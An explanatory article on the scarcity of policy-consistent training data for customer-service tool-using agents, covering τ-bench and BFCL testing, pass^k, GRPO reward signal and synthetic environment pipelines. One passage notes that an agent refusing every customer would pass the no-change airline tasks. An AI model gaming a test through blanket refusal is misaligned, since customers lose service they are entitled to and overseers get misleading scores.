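# Why policy-consistent training data for tool-using agents is scarce, and how it is made

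## Tool-using agents, business policies and tests of the final state

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts by calling software functions, reading the results and talking with a user. Companies want such agents for customer service tasks such as changing bookings, issuing refunds and updating accounts. Knowing whether a function call is allowed is often harder than making it. That depends on the company's business policy, the written rules on who may get a refund, which fares a customer may change and what proof of identity must come first. Researchers have built public tests of whether an agent can follow such a policy. Training data for teaching agents to do so is much scarcer, and there is a growing body of research on how to produce it.

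Suppose a customer asks an airline to move a Friday flight to Sunday. The agent's instructions contain the airline's policy, which allows changes on every fare except the cheapest. The agent asks for the customer's ID and booking number and calls a function that looks up the booking. It sees that the fare qualifies, searches for Sunday seats, quotes the difference in price and waits for the customer to agree before calling the function that rewrites the booking and charges the card. If the customer had bought the cheapest fare, the agent should refuse and change nothing, however hard the customer pushed.

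The tools and the database behind them form the agent's environment. The state is the full contents of that database at one moment. Changing a booking changes the state, but looking one up does not. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with every message, tool call and tool result in order. A trajectory is policy-consistent if every action and statement in it obeys the business policy. This is stricter than requiring only that the database end up with the right flight.

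Developers train agents for this kind of work in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate recorded good trajectories. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

In reinforcement learning, "policy" is the standard term for the learner, or more exactly for the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far. A paper on tool-using agents can therefore use "policy" for both the learner and the company's rules. Below, "business policy" always means the company's written rules, and the learner is called "the agent" or "the model".

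### From the form of a call to the state of the database

Early tests of tool use checked little beyond the function call. The best known is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in full. The model receives a request and a description of the available functions, then writes a call. A program parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, with the function's name at the top and its arguments beneath, and compares the tree with a reference answer and the function's specification. For a question about the weather in New York, a model passes if it writes a call to the weather function with the city set to New York. The method doesn't require running the functions, so it extends easily to thousands of them.

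A syntax check shows little about whether the flight change is correct. A rebooking call can have the right name, a real flight number and a valid card, and still break the rule about the cheapest fares. Whether it does depends on a database row that the check doesn't read. Earlier calls also change what later calls can do. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment that lowers an account balance and so determines whether the next transaction can go through.

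BFCL launched in February 2024 and added state-based tests with its third version that September, according to the release notes in G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's code repository. *LoopTool* (2025) reports that the third version has 4,951 cases, of which 3,951 are single-turn and 1,000 are multi-turn. In the multi-turn cases, the evaluation compares the state of the backend system after each turn with the correct state, and also compares the model's sequence of results with a minimal sequence that would complete the task. Zeng and colleagues' description of BFCL as a test of syntax without execution therefore fits only the single-turn cases, about four-fifths of the third version.

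Patil and colleagues found that leading models did very well on single calls but had more trouble with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on changing circumstances. Even the multi-turn cases have no company policy for the model to follow or customer who replies to it.

### The τ-bench family

τ-bench added both. It dates from June 2024, according to the announcement of Sierra's *τ³-Bench*; Sierra is a company that builds customer-service agents. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer from private instructions. The agent gets the business policy and the tools. The two converse until the matter is closed, and a program then performs a state check, comparing the database with the correct target state. The original had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

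A state check needs a target to compare against, and replay is a simple way to get one. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government collection of AI tests, uses replay for most of the banking tasks that were later added to the family. The program carries out the task's required actions on a fresh copy of the starting database and keeps the result as the expected state. The agent works on its own copy. If the two copies match at the end, the agent passes the database part of the test. The agent can look things up in a different order or phrase its questions differently without affecting this result, and a pleasant conversation doesn't count towards it. For the customer with the cheapest fare, the expected state is the same as the starting state.

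*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists five kinds of check that a task can use: the database comparison, tests of particular conditions in the final state, tests of whether the agent told the user certain facts, a search for required tool calls in the trajectory, and plain-language statements about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". In Inspect Evals' airline domain, a grading model judges the plain-language statements. Comparing databases remains the distinctive part of the design, although an agent can break some rules along the way and still produce a matching database.

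In the 2024 version, the customer could only talk. That is enough for changing a flight, but not for fixing a phone with no signal, where the customer has to go into the settings. So in June 2025 Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain in which the simulated user has tools too. The agent works on the company's customer records while the user operates a mock phone, and the agent has to talk the user through the repair. Success on a single attempt fell by around 20% when models had to guide a user instead of operating all the tools themselves. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from that spring, solved 34% of the telecom tasks. Newer models soon did much better, and GPT-5 solved 94% in Inspect Evals' own run.

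Sierra's team also made the telecom tasks in a new way. They wrote small faults and used a program to combine them into tasks, instead of writing each task by hand. Each fault has three pieces of code. An initialisation function creates the problem, for instance by switching the phone to airplane mode. A solution function is the tool call that repairs it. An assertion function tests the final state, for instance whether the phone's service status reads "connected". The program takes at most one fault from each of 15 groups and confirms that the combined task counts as solved after all the solution calls have run and not before. This produced 2,285 tasks, of which Barres and colleagues kept 114 for the benchmark, with a balanced mix of problem types and lengths. Once the tasks and their solutions were finished, they had a language model draft the business policy from them, and then refined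 it by hand.

The third version, τ³-bench, came out on 18 March 2026, according to Victor Barres, one of its makers. It included tests for voice agents and, according to the code repository of Sierra's *τ-Bench*, more than 75 corrections to faulty tasks. It also added a banking domain, which *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The retail, airline and telecom agents each have one policy file, while the banking agent must search 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens, to find the relevant rules. The banking agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 are mentioned only in the documents, so an agent that never finds the right page cannot take the right action. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card, together with its transaction history, require the agent to cancel it.

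| Domain | Added | Tasks | What the agent works with | Agent's tools | User's tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 2024 | 115 | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 7 write, 6 read | none |
| Airline | 2024 | 50 | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | 6 write, 6 read | none |
| Telecom | 2025 | 114 (from 2,285) | 5 plans, 9 lines, 4 customers | 6 write, 7 read | 15 write, 15 read |
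| Banking | 2026 | 97 | a banking database and 698 documents | 14 at the start, 51 to discover | some, which the agent must find and hand over |

Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026), a packaged edition for running agents on the benchmark, has 375 tasks in these four domains, one fewer than the total of the published sizes.

The best score when the banking domain was released was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2. Shi and colleagues then gave the model the documents it needed, so that it didn't have to search through all 698, and the best score rose only to 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in applying the rules to the customer's situation, which is the skill that training data for these agents would have to teach.

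### Succeeding every time

A company that handles thousands of flight changes cares more about how reliably its agent does the job than about whether it can do it at all. The τ-bench family measures this reliability with pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on a task has a pass^1 of 80%, but its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k instead of falling. For the same agent, pass@4 is above 99%.

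A benchmark's pass^k is an average over its tasks, so it cannot be calculated from the average pass^1 alone. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half. Its pass^1 is 80%, but its pass^4 is about 56%. In the banking results, the best agent's pass^1 of 25.5% would imply a pass^4 of about 0.4% if every task had been equally hard for it. The highest pass^4 that Shi and colleagues recorded was 13.4%, because the agents solved some tasks reliably and almost never solved many of the others.

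Agents' ability to succeed repeatedly on the same task has improved more slowly than their average success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task. One of their two benchmarks was the airline part of τ-bench, limited to the 26 tasks that had passed an audit for errors. Outcomes varied from run to run even though they switched off random sampling wherever the provider allowed it. Across all the models, agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again.

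### Test tasks, trajectories and task packages

"Data" for agents can refer to things with quite different uses. The transcript of one well-handled flight change is a training trajectory, which a model can learn to imitate through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But the transcript is a fixed record. If the model in training asks a different question, or offers the customer Saturday instead of Sunday, the transcript contains no reply.

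Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a developer can run repeatedly. A task package contains everything needed for one training task: the business policy, the environment, a starting state, instructions for the user simulator and a target state. For the flight change, these would be the airline's rules, its booking functions and database, the customer's existing Friday booking, a note on what the customer wants and will pay, and the database as it should look afterwards. A developer can then reset the database, start a new conversation and score the outcome as many times as needed, even though each conversation may go differently. The parts must also be consistent with one another, because if the target state includes a change that the airline's rules forbid, the agent earns reward for breaking those rules.

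A test task in τ-bench has the same parts as a task package, but it is used to measure an agent. It does this only if the agent has not trained on it, because a good score on a familiar task may reflect memory more than skill. Developers therefore cannot train agents on the public benchmark and still trust their scores on it.

The tests are public, but training data of matching complexity is not available at scale. Zeng and colleagues write that the benchmark provides a comprehensive test but that the community lacks the data to train agents to pass it. They built a data generator to fill this gap, so they have some interest in the gap being wide, but the public numbers support their claim. τ²-bench is officially divided into training and test tasks. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), a paper on generating training interactions, lists 40 retail, 20 airline and 40 telecom tasks in the test set, which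 leaves fewer than 200 tasks for training. *Trajectory2Gym* also used the same 50 airline tasks from the original τ-bench to build training interactions and, with new conversations, to evaluate the agent. It therefore does not present the result as evidence of success on unseen tasks.

Writing more tasks by hand is slow. For each of the 97 banking tasks, two reviewers who had not helped write it checked the target state and the list of necessary documents, and reviewers worked through at least one valid solution by hand. Combining small faults by program, as in the telecom domain, is much faster and produced 2,285 tasks, but an agent trained on all of them would see only one business policy and four customers.

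## What reinforcement learning needs, and why the supply falls short

Supervised fine-tuning needs only a file of good transcripts. At each point where the recorded agent spoke or called a tool, the training program gives the model the transcript so far and adjusts the model to make the recorded next step more likely. The file already contains the customer's replies and the tool results, so nobody has to run a booking system or play the customer.

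In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own trajectories, called rollouts, which soon diverge from any recorded trajectory. If the model charges the wrong card for the flight change, the environment has to carry out the charge so that a later lookup shows it and the model can notice and refund it. A task package makes this possible because it includes a working environment.

Most synthetic tool-use data does not allow this. Each example consists of a fixed request, a predefined call and a stored response, according to *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have still run reinforcement learning on such data by comparing the model's call with the recorded one. Xu and colleagues extended this approach by taking tasks with one correct call and making them harder with similar-looking tools, vaguer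 requests and noisy or failed results. They kept the correct call the same so that a program could usually still score the model's answer.

This raised a 14-billion-parameter model's overall score on BFCL's third version from 56.5% to 59.9%. But its score on the multi-turn cases fell from 15.6% to 14.9%, while imitating a large public collection of transcripts raised it to 18.3%. Xu and colleagues were not trying to train agents for long tasks with a changing state, and practice on single calls did not produce that skill.

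### When a task gives no signal

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several rollouts of the same task with one another. ("Policy" in the name means the model.) Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Evolving Synthetic Data to Verifiable-Reward RL*, used it to train agents for τ²-bench. The model attempts a task G times, and each rollout i earns a reward Rᵢ. In their set-up the reward is 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise. The advantage of a rollout is

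Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Training makes the model's choices in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how strongly one update can push.

If the model attempts the flight change eight times and succeeds six times, μ is 0.75 and σ is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would be about +2.65 and each failure's about −0.38, so a success affects the model's update more when it is rare.

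If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs need a rule to avoid dividing by it.) The model learns nothing from the task that time, although the eight conversations take just as much compute to run.

How often this happens depends on how hard the task is for the model. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all eight succeed is p⁸ and the chance that all eight fail is (1 − p)⁸, so the chance of mixed outcomes is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

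| Model's success rate on the task | Chance of mixed outcomes in eight rollouts |
|---|---|
| 2% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |

Larger groups help with both very hard and very easy tasks. With 64 rollouts instead of eight, a task with a 2% success rate gives mixed outcomes 73% of the time, but takes eight times as much compute. Gao and colleagues divided 512 rollouts per step in different ways on the airline tasks. Eight tasks with 64 rollouts each gave a final score of 70.5%, and 32 tasks with 16 each gave 69.5%, so neither split had a clear advantage. They also dropped groups with identical outcomes from each batch, which helped.

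A developer therefore wants tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't, and which tasks qualify changes as the model learns. Gao and colleagues report both pass^4 and pass@4 on test tasks, and the difference between the two is the share of tasks on which four attempts had mixed outcomes. For one 30-billion-parameter model on the telecom tasks, this share was 24% before any training, 29% after supervised fine-tuning and 14% after reinforcement learning. By the end, the model solved every task at least once in four attempts and 86% of them all four times. Training tasks of similar difficulty would also stop producing mixed outcomes as the model improved, and the developer would need harder ones.

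At the start of training, a model may succeed too rarely for reinforcement learning to work. Training it first to imitate transcripts can raise its success rate enough. The Chinese company Meituan did this for its LongCat model, using a moderate number of synthetic trajectories. Meituan's LongCat Team (2026) writes in the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* that large-scale reinforcement learning is often inefficient and unstable in a model without basic agent skills.

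Developers can also remove tasks that are too hard. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, generated thousands of tasks for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and kept those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This removes impossible tasks, but a task with a 1% success rate has a good chance of passing the filter and would give mixed outcomes in only 8% of groups of eight attempts.

DeepSeek's figures also suggest that difficulty varied widely within the set. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded in 12% of single attempts and solved 26% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved about 40% of them in four attempts, so many must have been almost impossible for that model.

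### How many tasks a training run uses

A training run of 1,000 steps with 64 tasks per step involves 64,000 task visits. If the run drew on 20,000 tasks, the number that Zeng and colleagues generated for *LOGIGEN*, each task would come up about three times. The original τ-bench has 165 tasks, so each would come up about 390 times and, at eight rollouts per visit, the model would attempt it more than 3,000 times.

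The model would probably pass most of the 165 tasks every time long before the end of training, so the later groups would give no signal. It could also memorize the answers. After hundreds of attempts at the same customer's task, it may correctly refuse a refund for that booking without having learned to apply the fare rule, and so be no better prepared for a new customer.

Some runs are shorter. Gao and colleagues' training curves for telecom cover about 80 steps of 32 tasks each, which comes to 2,560 visits, or about 16 for each of 165 tasks. A small set can therefore support a short run for one or two kinds of business, especially if the agent has already learned much of what it needs from supervised fine-tuning. Longer runs need thousands of tasks, and so does training an agent to follow the rules of companies it hasn't seen.

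### Why real service records do not fill the gap

Companies that offer customer service already hold records of real conversations that could supply tasks, but Xu and colleagues describe real tool-calling logs as sparse, hard to access, privacy-sensitive and biased towards calls that worked. They give these problems as background and do not measure them. Even a record of one flight change can contain a name, an ID, travel plans and payment details. To share it safely, a company would have to replace these details consistently in the conversation, the tool results and the database, or the task would no longer make sense.

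The bias towards successful calls matters because an agent also has to learn what to do when a tool returns an error or a rule blocks the request. If the records contain few such cases, more records of the same kind won't help much.

Public text can't replace company records. The LongCat team found that long sequences of tool use are extremely scarce in ordinary text collections, which are mostly natural language. To fill part of the gap, they took tutorials and other step-by-step instructions, defined tools that could carry out the steps, and rewrote the material as conversations between a user and an agent. This produces more transcripts, but no databases to go with them.

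The lack of a database is probably the greatest obstacle to using service records for reinforcement learning. This is an inference from how the training works, since none of these teams tested it. A log contains only the rows that the employee looked up, so if a model searches for anything else, there are no results to return.

The company might be able to restore an old backup in a test system, but outside researchers could not. The company also could not let a model practise on the live system, where the model's mistakes would affect real bookings. Training also requires many copies of the system running at once. The LongCat team's training set-up can run up to 32,000 environments simultaneously.

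Another likely problem is that staff sometimes break the written rules. An employee may refund a non-refundable ticket out of goodwill, or skip an identity check for a regular customer. A target state taken from the record of such a case would reward the model for doing the same. This is also an inference, and a weaker one, because the frequency surely varies by company. Even if exceptions are rare, a developer would have to check every record against the rules in force that day to find them.

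### High scores despite scarce public data

Leading models do well on state-based tests, which seems odd if training data is so scarce. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, has JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at the top with 99.1%, followed by GLM-4.7-Flash with 98.8%. Some of these models are small, so a high telecom score no longer requires one of the largest.

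Airline results have plateaued at lower scores. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, runs these tasks continuously. GPT-5.1 led the 20 November 2026 results on its *τ²-Bench: Airline* page with 80.0%. A month earlier, Claude Fable 5 led with 80.2%, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 78.7%, GPT-5.1 77.1% and GPT-6 Astra only 68.0%. Top scores typically vary by two or three points between runs, so their order means little. But GPT-6 Astra scored clearly lower than the much older GPT-5.1, which suggests that this test no longer tracks general ability closely.

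Airline scores also include tasks in which the right action is to change nothing, and OpenRouter points out that an agent that turns every customer away would pass those. Faulty tasks are another reason for caution, at least with older results. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set, 24 of its 50 tasks have known problems such as incorrect answer keys or contradictions in the policy.

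Scores in the banking domain have risen quickly, but the best models still fail about half the tasks. In a later update on the benchmark that Shi and colleagues designed, Sierra reported a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6% for GPT-5.5, compared with 25.5% and 9.3% for GPT-5.2 at the release in March 2026. By 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The two testers' set-ups may differ, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

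So the puzzle mainly concerns the older domains. One possible explanation is that the benchmark's public tasks have leaked into training data. OpenRouter thinks such leakage inflates scores less than on a question-and-answer test, because the agent still has to carry out each step correctly on a live database. A better-documented explanation is that laboratories make their own environments.

### What laboratories disclose

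DeepSeek used 1,827 synthetic environments with 4,417 tasks for general tool use. To build them, an AI agent started with a task category, such as planning a trip, collected data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote a set of tools. It then proposed a simple task and wrote two programs, one to solve the task through the tools and one to check the answer. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised the programs until the solution passed. It then made the task harder step by step, adding tools where necessary. The tasks were difficult even for other companies' models. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-Thinking had the highest success rate on a single attempt, at 62%.

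DeepSeek tested whether this practice carried over to other work by taking a model that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning and training it with reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench and on two other tool-use tests whose environments it had not trained on. A comparison model whose reinforcement learning covered only code and search did not improve on these tests.

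DeepSeek's published example looks little like customer service. A traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel or restaurant, and has a meal budget that depends on the hotel's price. One tool submits the plan, and the rest only look things up. The traveller sets the conditions, and there is no company policy. If the other tasks are similar, a laboratory can raise its τ²-bench score without much policy-consistent data. The model may be learning more general skills, such as keeping track of many conditions and checking facts before it acts.

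The LongCat team worked on a larger scale, with more than 10,000 environments in over 20 domains. For each domain, their system designs more than 60 tools and the databases behind them, then writes the code. More than 95% of the designs become working tools. Each task has a description, a user profile and a list of grading criteria. The finished model scored 88.2% on τ²-bench. Meituan announced that it was releasing the model's weights, but did not mention the environments in that announcement.

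The phone maker Xiaomi trained a model on more than 100,000 code tasks, as well as terminal work, web development and general tool use, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). It found that the gains from training on code extended to other kinds of tasks. This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's result, but Xiaomi's model may not have had to learn general tool use from code alone, because its training data already included it.

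All three companies have released model weights and write openly about their training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably have similar or larger collections of tasks too, judging by their models' scores and their resources. It is harder to guess how many of those tasks involve long business policies.

### A shortage in public

Laboratories also lack ready-made data. The LongCat team, for example, complained that trajectories were scarce. But laboratories can pay to generate environments, run thousands of them and discard most of the results, so their shortage is mainly one of cost and quality. A university group or a small company depends much more on what others have published.

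The public supply of environments is growing. Prime Intellect, a company that develops open models, hosts a public collection called the Environments Hub. The company's paper *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that the hub gained more than 500 environments within a few months and describes the hub's aim as narrowing the gap with proprietary training systems. The environments used for the INTELLECT-3 model cover mathematics, code, science, logic, research and software engineering, but not customer service.

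Research on tool use has produced sets that come closer. *EnvSched* (2026), a paper on choosing among training tasks, reports that *EnvFactory* (2026) has 85 environments and 953 tasks, *EnvScaler* (2026) has 191 environments and about 7,000 tasks, and Agent World Model has 1,000 environments backed by databases. With the 64,000 visits in the earlier example, a model would go through *EnvFactory*'s tasks about 67 times and *EnvScaler*'s about nine times.

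Gao and colleagues have also published their code and data. Training on this data raised their 30-billion-parameter model's telecom score from 28.5% to 95.6%, so a fairly small team can match the leading models on one benchmark if it makes suitable data. The team still needed 64 to 80 Nvidia H200 processors. It also trained and tested the model on the same three domains, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle another company's rules.

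Training on the wrong kind of public data can make a model worse. *EnvScaler* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on examples from APIGen, an earlier system for generating function calls, and the model's τ-bench score fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. The EnvScaler team had an interest in this result because it was comparing APIGen with its own data, but a drop of that size suggests that plentiful examples of correct calls are a poor substitute for tasks with rules, a customer and a database.

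## What existing data pipelines produce and what they leave out

Public datasets for tool use hold more than a million examples. Most of these examples come from pipelines that start with the tools and have a language model write a customer request to suit them. Some pipelines pick the whole sequence of tool calls before writing the request, a method called reverse synthesis.

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the method with two calls. A program picks two functions from a bank's list, one that checks a balance and then one that makes a transfer. A language model invents a request that would explain both calls, such as "Pay my bill". The pipeline then fills in an account and an amount, gets a result for each call (by running it or by having a model make one up), and has a model write the agent's closing message. The correct calls are known from the start, so nobody has to solve the task, and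 a program can repeat the process for thousands of functions.

The balance check is the weak point. The pipeline chose the transfer before it generated the balance, so the balance is sufficient. At a real bank, the agent's next step depends on the balance. If the account holds $40 and the bill is $80, the agent must suggest something else instead of making the transfer. A model that imitates thousands of invented examples may learn to check the balance and then transfer the money regardless of the result.

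A pipeline could also generate a sequence in which the agent checks the balance, finds it too low, and refuses the request. To do this consistently, it would need a written rule about overdrafts and an account that actually holds $40. Having these probably matters more than whether the pipeline writes the request or the calls first.

### Invented tools and real servers

*ToolACE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from a team led by Huawei, aimed to cover as many kinds of tool as possible. A model read manuals, tutorials and software documentation, listed what the tools in them could do, and wrote new function definitions from the list. Together with some real functions, this gave 26,507 functions in 390 domains. To make a conversation, the pipeline picks a few functions and has language models play the user, the assistant and the tool. The model playing the tool reads the function's description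 and makes up a plausible result. ToolACE picks the functions but not the order of the calls, so it is reverse synthesis only in a loose sense.

ToolACE also adjusts each conversation to the model that will learn from it. The measure of difficulty is that model's loss on the recorded answer,

H = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where x is the request, t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the answer, and p is the probability that the model gives to each token. A low loss means that the model could nearly have written the answer itself, and a loss that stays high after training suggests that the answer is too hard. The pipeline then tells the simulated user to ask for something harder or easier.

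A program checks that each function exists and that the call includes the required arguments in the right format. Language models then check for made-up arguments, unfinished tasks and implausible tool results. None of these checks requires running a function. They can catch a badly formed transfer but not one that overdraws an account, because there is no account balance to check.

In *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) recorded models calling real tools. They collected about 2,800 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside software. They kept the 871 that anyone can reach over the internet without a key or an account, and of those, the 495 whose tools worked in a trial. Five models wrote tasks, each for up to three tools. Three models, each running in one of two agent frameworks (programs that pass a model's calls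 to the tools), then carried out the tasks. This produced 1,527,259 trajectories, including 567,262 multi-turn conversations.

TOUCAN uses only servers that need no account, which makes them easy to use but unlikely to hold anyone's bookings or payments. Most of its tools therefore probably look things up and change little. The servers also belong to other people, so a developer cannot reset them to an earlier state. To filter the trajectories, a program removes those without tool calls or with failed tool responses and records whether the agent used the expected tools in the expected order. A judge model rates how complete and concise each trajectory is, but there is no target state to check the result against.

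### Blueprints for an existing shop and airline

*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues at Salesforce, 2025) starts with a company policy and a working database. It takes both from τ-bench's retail and airline domains, along with 15 functions that read the database and 13 that change it. The functions are arranged in a graph, where an arrow runs from one to another if the second can use the first one's result and the policy allows the pair. A random walk through the graph produces a candidate set of calls, which a language model turns into a blueprint containing an instruction for the customer, the correct actions and the facts that the agent should report.

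A program runs the actions on the τ-bench database and records what changed. The team also rewrote the policy as Python tests, which can catch conflicts between actions, such as returning and cancelling the same order. A committee of language models then votes on whether the actions do what the customer asked. When a blueprint fails, the generator receives the reasons and tries again. This feedback raised the success rate from 28% to 70%. To make longer tasks, the team combined blueprints that had already passed and ran the policy tests on the result.

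The pipeline generates the conversation last, with one model playing the customer and GPT-4o playing the agent, and allows up to three attempts per task. It keeps a trajectory if the final database matches the blueprint and the agent reported the right facts. 67% of the simulations succeeded. The method is still reverse synthesis, because the calls come before the request, but it has rules, a database and a state check.

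The pipeline therefore contains nearly everything a task package needs, but Salesforce's release consists of 5,000 trajectories. The paper leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

### Workflows from text and tools from questions

*Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents GEM, a pipeline that doesn't need existing tools and resembles what the LongCat team did with tutorials. The researchers, some of them from Meituan, sampled about 250,000 passages of web text and found that around 14% described a multi-step procedure. For each procedure, a model lists the steps and defines functions to carry them out. A stronger model then writes the entire conversation in one go, including the rules, the customer's messages, the agent's calls and the tools' results. A further pass makes the conversation longer and harder. The finished conversations average 46 turns and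 16.3 tool calls, compared with 18.5 turns and 4.3 calls in APIGen-MT.

GEM's data contains rules and refusals. In one conversation about photo editing, text must be between 8 and 96 points. The agent turns down a larger size, suggests one within the limit and later tries another printer after an error. But the agent's calls don't run in an actual photo editor. A program checks the form of the calls, and a judge model checks that the arguments come from the conversation. If the model writing the conversation loses track by turn 30 of a change it made in turn 10, there is no database to check the conversation against.

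*ASTRA* (2026), from the Chinese property platform Beike, describes separate pipelines for imitation and reinforcement learning. The imitation data starts with documentation for 19,036 tools. A model proposes chains of tool calls, and a program recombines them by random walks. A model also writes the tasks, some to fit a chain and some from the tool descriptions alone. Some tools are actually run. For the others, a model simulates the results, and the pipeline makes 20% of those simulated calls fail.

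For reinforcement learning, Beike's team starts with a question that breaks down into smaller ones with known answers. A model writes a Python function for each smaller question that needs a tool, and the pipeline accepts the function only if running it produces the answer. A developer can rerun these environments freely, and a program can score every attempt. If the agent solves n̂ of n smaller questions with c calls, then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

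r = n̂ / n,  p = n̂ / c,  reward = 2pr / (p + r)

An agent that solves all four smaller questions gets a reward of 1 if it makes four calls and 0.67 if it makes eight. Penalizing extra calls is reasonable for research questions, but in customer service some of them would look up the fare or the customer's identity. Unless the task counted those lookups as questions too, the reward would discourage the agent from making these checks. These environments also have no company policy, and an attempt ends when the model stops calling tools, so it involves no conversation with a customer.

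### The Baidu team's three charges

Zeng and colleagues argue that pipelines that start from tools produce data with no feedback from real execution, too many smooth successes, too few refusals, and no state to verify against. Their comparison table puts ToolACE and TOUCAN in a single row, which lists no explicit policy, mocked or external tools, no starting state, and rule-based checks that do not compare states. Their own dataset, LOGIGEN, is the only training set in the table with rules built into the database. It comes out best because they chose columns that match their design principles. The table omits APIGen-MT, GEM and ASTRA.

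The criticism about execution applies to ToolACE and GEM, in which language models write the tool results. It does not apply to TOUCAN, whose agents called live servers, or APIGen-MT, whose agents worked on τ-bench's database. ASTRA's imitation data mixes real and invented results, but its reinforcement-learning tools all run as code. TOUCAN is a weaker exception, though, because its filter removes every trajectory with a failed tool response and leaves real feedback that is almost always positive.

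Some existing datasets do include cases in which the agent should not call a tool. ToolACE has conversations in which the right answer involves no tool. TOUCAN used 119,300 examples for its own training, and 40,000 of them, about a third, contain a request that none of the available tools can handle. But recognizing that no tool applies is a different skill from obeying a policy. When a customer who bought the cheapest fare asks to change a flight, the agent has the function to do it and must decide not to use it because the policy forbids the change.

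Some evidence suggests that models learn only the kind of refusal in their training data. Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on TOUCAN to compare that dataset with their own method, which makes single-call tasks harder for reinforcement learning. The model's score for recognising irrelevant requests on BFCL rose from 69.3% to 76.3%, but its score on the "Special" part of ACEBench, which includes requests with missing or faulty details, fell from 68.6% to 27.3%. The team's presentation could favour its own method, but that does not obviously explain so large a drop.

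APIGen-MT probably contains few refusals for another reason. Its random walk follows calls that the policy allows, and its generator concentrates on functions that change the database, so the process would seldom produce a request that should end with no change. This is an inference from the design, since the published statistics cover success rates and lengths, not refusals.

Prabhakar and colleagues discard failed trajectories, which they list as a limitation, and Zeng and colleagues apply the same kind of filter to their imitation data. This filter does not by itself remove correct refusals. If an agent correctly refuses a refund, the database stays as it should and the trajectory passes. But for the data to contain such refusals, the tasks have to include forbidden requests.

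The criticism about state is correct for ToolACE, TOUCAN and GEM but wrong for APIGen-MT. It is partly correct for ASTRA, which checks answers but not changes to records. Zeng and colleagues' own table also contradicts the general claim, because it includes two pipelines that start from tools and still verify the outcome. They class *EnvScaler* and another pipeline, AgentScaler, as tool-first, but list both as having executable simulators and state-based checks.

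The objection that Xu and colleagues make to most synthetic data, that it consists of fixed examples, does fit both TOUCAN and APIGen-MT.

### One comparison on the same model

For GEM, Xu and colleagues trained the same two Qwen3 models on several datasets and tested them on τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. Besides the datasets above, they included Simia, built around τ-bench's airline and retail domains, and MUA, from a project on reinforcement learning with simulated users. The scores are averages over four attempts at each task.

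| Training data | Built in the test's domains? | 8B, airline | 8B, retail | 32B, airline | 32B, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.0% | 38.2% | 21.0% | 43.2% |
| APIGen-MT | yes | 23.5% | 42.5% | 36.0% | 44.5% |
| Simia | yes | 35.5% | 43.2% | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| TOUCAN | no | 20.5% | 26.3% | 30.0% | 43.9% |
| MUA | not listed as such | 20.5% | 30.3% | 33.0% | 49.6% |
| GEM | no, with a reservation | 22.0% | 44.5% | 35.5% | 55.5% |

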